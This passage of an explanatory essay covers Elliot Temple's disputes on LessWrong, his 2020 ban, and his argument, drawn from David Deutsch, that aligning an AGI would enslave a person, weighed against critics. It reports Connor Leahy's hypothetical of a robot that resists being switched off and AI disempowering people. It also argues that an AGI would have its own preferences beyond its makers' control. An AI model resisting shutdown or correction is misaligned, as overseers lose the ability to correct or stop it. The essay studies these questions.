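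Temple's better complaint was about LessWrong as a whole: no member would point to a written refutation of Popper and stand by it. Popper is a famous philosopher, and a community devoted to reasoning could be expected to have one member who would. One person would have to write the refutation only once. Some members did offer arguments. The user Viliam wrote that without induction nobody could expect the laws of physics to be the same tomorrow. Temple's supporter replied that this was an old objection and told Viliam to look up what the Popperian Rafe Champion had said about it. Paths Forward lets people reuse an existing answer, but the supporter gave only an author's name.

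Temple's replies on presentation also went badly. The user JenniferRM asked for a plain series of posts on what induction is and what goes wrong when people believe in it. Temple answered that such material already existed and asked what value JenniferRM had to offer in return. Kaj Sotala, another member, said it was the writer's job to convince readers, and that rewriting a piece until it persuades them is not duplicate work. Temple later posted a summary of critical rationalism of about 1,500 words in the thread. He also offered to demonstrate what his philosophy could do by explaining what was wrong with any twin study a reader thought sound. This was a fair test, but the reader he was addressing made a joke about yachts instead of naming a study.

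The most damaging comment about the rules came from gjm, who had already spent hours discussing induction with Temple on LessWrong's Slack chat. By gjm's account, Temple objected that gjm was not following Paths Forward and then lost interest in induction. Temple said gjm resisted keeping track of unanswered points, which gjm denied. Either way, a dispute about method ended a discussion with a willing critic. The rules are meant to help people correct errors, so this was a failure by Temple's own standard.

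### The ban of 2020

Temple returned to LessWrong in 2020, and that September the moderators banned him for two years. They cited long, unproductive discussions, "a history of threats against people who engage with him", and his being by far the most downvoted user in the site's history. They added that the ban was not a personal judgement of him. They also banned a second account for two years, for what they called almost completely separate reasons. They said its owner had created it mainly to attack Temple, signed him up for large amounts of spam and used fake accounts on forums he visited.

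As an example of the "threats", one user who defended the ban pointed to a comment in which Temple said he would copy a discussion to another site. The word did not refer to violence. Max Kaye, a member of Temple's community, replied that copying public comments to criticise them threatens nobody. gjm looked at the recent copies and thought them probably acceptable, but recalled that in 2017 Temple had published conversations from the Slack chat, in at least one case after a participant had said no. Temple's blog also listed people who had stopped discussing with the Fallible Ideas group. One commenter said that knowing about the list would make them uneasy about talking to Temple at all. Kaye was on it and didn't mind. Temple discussed the ban with Kaye on a video stream and edited the list, removing emails and rewording its opening.

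Kaye's main defence was that Temple had been improving. Temple had made his commenting policy less demanding, and his overall score had risen. Readers had given positive scores to his post on the conjunction fallacy and to two later posts. Kaye also objected that the moderators had given no warning and that no published rule forbade unproductive conversations. A defender of the ban said there had been a warning, but Kaye thought it dated from three years earlier. A moderator replied that moderators had to consider the effect on everyone else as well as the chance that Temple would change.

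Kaye was right about the procedure, because a warning would have taken the moderators little effort and Temple had just shown that he could adjust. But the moderators were entitled to decide what kind of discussion they wanted to host, and Temple makes similar decisions about his own forum. He charges $20 to post there, with free access for people who can't afford it, because he thinks he shouldn't talk with anyone who values the discussion at less than that.

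### Other audiences

Temple had a smoother time on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. His profile there shows a score of 306. He asked whether the forum had any organised method of debate and listed eighteen issues that one should cover, including stopping conditions and insults. Only one person answered, saying that few people would commit to replying after they got tired, and that research by the nonprofit Ought had shown how much effort it takes to resolve every branch of an argument.

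One reader, Corentin Biteau, agreed to a debate. *Debate about Biased Methodology* concerns whether Biteau needed a written policy, given that he had already changed his mind on large questions such as whether industrial civilisation is good. Temple thought good intentions did not protect against bias. This worry is reasonable, but a record of changed opinions is at least some evidence of openness, and a written policy is useless if nobody invokes it. Temple left the forum over a licensing rule from December 2022 that allowed anyone to republish and sell members' posts.

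The contrast between the two forums makes it hard to treat Temple's scores as a measure of whether his ideas are right. LessWrong's members vote according to what they want to see more of, so a low score shows that they did not enjoy or benefit from a post, but is little evidence about whether induction is possible. Temple still held the same views on induction in 2026, when he returned to LessWrong with an essay admitting a series of mistakes. One reader liked it and thanked him for defending people who decline to take strong stances on things they know nothing about, but disliked the word "debate" and preferred "collaborative truth seeking". Temple wrote *In Defense of Debate* in response. That May, his profile still showed −981, apparently his total score, and an offer to put major effort into resolving any disagreement on request.

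Temple says that being open to debate had not corrected his views on nutrition. As with *Silent Spring*, he changed his mind only through his own reading, in this case of some little-known books and papers.

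## Views on artificial general intelligence and alignment

Temple also disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about what an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be. Most people use the term to mean a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* also defines it by ability, and notes that no test for it is universally accepted. Temple thinks an AGI would be a person. Alignment is the effort to make an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. If Temple is right, aligning an AGI would mean trying to control what a person can think.

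### The argument that alignment is enslavement

Temple's argument has four premises:

1. Creating knowledge takes conjecture and criticism.
2. A machine able to do this in general, on any subject, would be a person like a human being.
3. It would therefore have preferences of its own and want pay for its work.
4. To build a person so that they cannot hold certain ideas is to enslave them.

Temple concludes that aligning an AGI by limiting the ideas it can hold would enslave it. He says that David Deutsch's ideas imply this.

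The first premise is Popper's account of learning. The *Index of Entries*, an unofficial list of Temple's terms, defines knowledge as "error-corrected information adapted to a purpose" and describes ideas as literally evolving, as genes do. This definition doesn't require a brain, so a computer with the right program could create knowledge too.

Deutsch explains the second premise by saying that people are universal, meaning that they can reach any idea and criticise it. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he contrasts this with biological evolution, which has to move in small steps that each produce a living organism. An engineer can suggest a new kind of tailplane in one sentence and reject it without building a series of aircraft that won't fly. Deutsch says that children are universal in this sense and that AGIs would be too.

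Temple made a similar claim in an old exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, about whether genes explain human emotions. He said that genes had built brains that can create any knowledge, and that the rest of the brain's design hardly matters as a result. He added that someone who builds a house doesn't thereby gain influence over the termites in its walls. By the same reasoning, an AGI's designers would have little lasting influence on its values. But people everywhere feel hunger and pain, and most eat, although some go on hunger strike. So a mind that can reach any idea can still be strongly influenced by how it was built.

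Deutsch has also made much of the case for the third premise. He told Naval that an AGI would want to live and to work on problems it likes, and would have to buy the resources to do so. If it copied itself within one computer, each copy would have half the memory and half the processing time. If the copy moved to a second computer, somebody would have to pay for it. Deutsch presumes that the AGI would own the first computer, since it serves as a body, and anyone who doesn't own their body is "a slave". He expects that voting rules would have to change for a person who can make a billion copies of themselves, but he thinks this can be solved with goodwill.

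That remark about slavery concerns ownership. Deutsch came closer to the fourth premise in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon. He dismissed hopes of programming an AGI so that it could not harm people or adopt particular theories, and he warned against enslaving intelligence for the sake of safety. Taking Children Seriously, which opposes coercing children for their own good, reflects the same attitude. People outside this circle have also compared AGI to slavery. Peter Mawhorter, writing on Wellesley College's computer science site, argues that anyone who promises that AGI will bring a post-scarcity economy is advocating slavery, whether they realise it or not.

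### What Temple asked AI-risk researchers

In his short LessWrong post *Questions about AGI's Importance*, Temple asked why anyone expects AGIs to think better than humans. He also asked whether there is an argument that people's problems with thinking come mainly from their hardware, and whether anyone had thought much about parenting or educating AGIs.

These questions follow from the second premise. If people can already reach any idea, an AGI could differ from them only in speed, memory and what it has learned. What it learns would depend on its upbringing, as it does with children. But speed alone could matter a great deal. A mind a thousand times faster than ours would finish a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. Education is not a complete answer either, since some people with kind parents and good schools still do terrible things, and an AGI might have advantages that few of them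 had.

In his 2017 open letter to MIRI's researchers, which LessWrong received badly, Temple wrote that induction is impossible and that their approach to AGI was mistaken for reasons Popper had explained decades earlier. He asked how they proposed to resolve the disagreement and whether any of them had written a serious answer to Popper. He also asked how an outsider who knew of a mistake in their work could get someone to take responsibility for dealing with it. MIRI's research forum was limited to technical topics, so he wanted to know where he could criticise the philosophy behind them.

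Temple thought that a design for an AGI has to include some account of how it creates knowledge. In his view, a design based on a wrong account won't produce a general intelligence, and safety research based on the same account will describe a machine that nobody can build and may miss the problems of the one that somebody does build. He criticised Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, on the grounds that a hypothesis can be short because it leaves out explanations and answers to critics. He also said that people who believe in induction never argue for it by induction but write ordinary explanatory arguments, which suggested to him that they rely on some other theory of knowledge without saying so.

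MIRI's work at the time depended on the kind of probabilities Temple rejects. "Logical Induction", which MIRI published shortly before its fundraising post of late 2016, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, the method should come to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. Temple could accept that figure as a claim about how often each digit occurs, but he could not accept a probability that a major conjecture is true.

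Even so, Popper's criticism could not refute the mathematics. "Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm with certain properties exists, and the proof holds whether or not people learn by induction. Temple's criticism applies to the further claim that such an algorithm is a useful model of a thinking machine. It is also less relevant to MIRI's current work. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical alignment research and sought to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", a goal someone can favour or oppose without having any view on how to assign probabilities to conjectures.

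AGI is not a major subject of Critical Fallibilism. The *Index of Entries* covers 217 terms and has no entry under A for AGI or alignment. In *How I Write a Lot*, Temple says that people looking for somewhere to discuss ideas can ask an AI, and that Google's Gemini found two philosophy forums. This does not show whether he thinks such a model understands philosophy. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, he said that existing programs do not learn, because their programmers create the knowledge and the machine does the grunt work. Other followers of Deutsch have written long criticisms of recent AI forecasts, but Temple does not necessarily share their views.

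### Shaping a mind before it exists

A defender of alignment can accept that an AGI would be a person and still reject the fourth premise. Slavery takes away the freedom of someone who already exists and has other plans, but when engineers choose a new mind's first values, nobody exists yet to coerce. Engineers also can't avoid choosing, because a mind with no inclinations would have no reason to do anything. Evolution gave human beings an attachment to their children, and we do not think of loving parents as slaves to their genes.

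This reply works well against the charge that any shaping of values is enslavement, but less well if the designers make a mind that enjoys serving them and can never reconsider. If a government could breed people who were unable to imagine leaving their jobs, most of us would think it had wronged them, even if they never complained. Whether shaping a mind's values wrongs it depends on whether it can later question them, and Temple's fourth premise is about minds that cannot.

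Much alignment research does not aim to restrict an AGI to a fixed list of permitted ideas. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, a LessWrong post, predicts disaster if people build a highly capable AGI with hand-coded goals. It recommends a value learner, which acts on its current understanding of human preferences while trying to improve that understanding. Such a machine could consider any idea about ethics, but its purpose would still be to satisfy human preferences. Temple could reasonably ask when it would be allowed to work for itself.

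The defenders also face a difficulty over timing. Developers today do much of their work on a model's conduct after its initial training, by testing it and training it further. If the model were already a person at that stage, the defenders could not say that there was nobody to coerce.

### Danger without personhood

Other critics reject the second premise, or think it makes no difference to safety. The chess program Stockfish can beat Magnus Carlsen without caring about chess or wanting prize money. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI-safety campaigner Connor Leahy argues that energy, intelligence and knowledge of one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system will by default disempower whoever gets in its way. In answer to the suggestion that we could switch it off, he first imagines a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot can't fetch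 coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent that. This argument applies whether or not the robot has feelings or deserves wages.

A follower of Deutsch might answer that a machine which cannot create new explanations would lose to people who can, because they would think of defences it was not prepared for. This is a good reason to doubt that a chess program could take over the world, but it does not apply to a system that invents new strategies in engineering, persuasion and computer security but has no interests of its own. The two sides' dispute is over whether such a system is possible.

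Deutsch has also argued that nobody can foresee the future growth of knowledge. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong discussion of a talk Deutsch gave to the Oxford Transhumanists, one reader replied that we can't predict a good chess program's moves but can still predict that it will win. This is right about chess because its goal and rules are fixed, but it is a weaker guide to the wider world, where people can change the rules.

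In the same discussion, Temple defended Deutsch's claim that good people make faster progress than bad ones, because peaceful and cooperative societies are better at it. A reader brought up the Europeans who violently colonised North America. Temple answered that Deutsch would regard the colonisers as the better side, since their societies were more open to new ideas. Even if that were true, it would not be reassuring, because the people with less advanced technology lost their land, and those who fear AGI expect humanity to be in the same position.

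### The case for risk without Bayes

The case for AI risk does not need Bayesian epistemology either. A discussion between Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson on the podcast Conversations with Coleman opens with a simple version of the argument. It says that if we build something much smarter than humanity that we do not understand, we could not shape its preferences, and it does not care about us, we will probably die. The word "probably" expresses a degree of confidence, but the argument would be just as worrying without it. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but he worries about mayhem because nobody knows how to make these machines do what we want.

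A fallibilist could even make the case in Temple's own terms. If the goal is to develop AI without losing the ability to correct our mistakes, it is a decisive criticism of a plan that it gives a machine irreversible control before anyone knows how to detect its errors. Popper's method relies on people surviving their bad guesses to make better ones. Temple could reply that a plan to control AGI might itself be an irreversible mistake, but then he would be weighing one danger against another or looking for a third plan.

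### Whether creating knowledge requires a person

The disagreement is therefore about whether something can create knowledge across many subjects without being a person. If "person" means anything that can do this, the second premise is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that an AGI would have preferences or want to be paid. If the word means someone with interests of their own, the premise is a substantial claim about minds, and a system that produced new explanations in many fields but had no interests would refute it.

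The premise has some merit. Inquirers have to decide which problems are worth their time, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that on every subject without preferring some problems to others. But preferring one problem to another is very different from wanting a salary or being able to suffer. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist, which leaves open whether that scientist would be a person. Deutsch told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. He prefers argument to proof in any case, but the lack of a theory should still make both sides less sure whether an AGI would be a person.

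AI-written proofs from late 2026 challenge the premise without settling it. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", describes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23. They settle a problem open since the late 1970s by showing that, over ordinary numbers, nobody can compute a matrix's permanent, a quantity similar to its determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in "VP ≠ VNP", called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". This knowledge is hard to credit to the programmers, as Temple once did with earlier software, because they had no proof to put into the machine. Deutsch cannot easily treat mathematics as a special case either, since he holds that people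 create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other. The proofs therefore show that a machine can create important new knowledge in mathematics. They do not show that it can do so in every field, and mathematics is unusually favourable because a program such as Lean can check a finished proof. Both of these proofs have Lean versions. Nor do they show whether the systems have interests. Asking the systems would not help much, because developers can train a model to say that it wants wages or that it wants nothing. Someone who accepts the second premise can say that these systems are still too narrow to be people, or that they are people already, but will need to explain what evidence would decide between the two.
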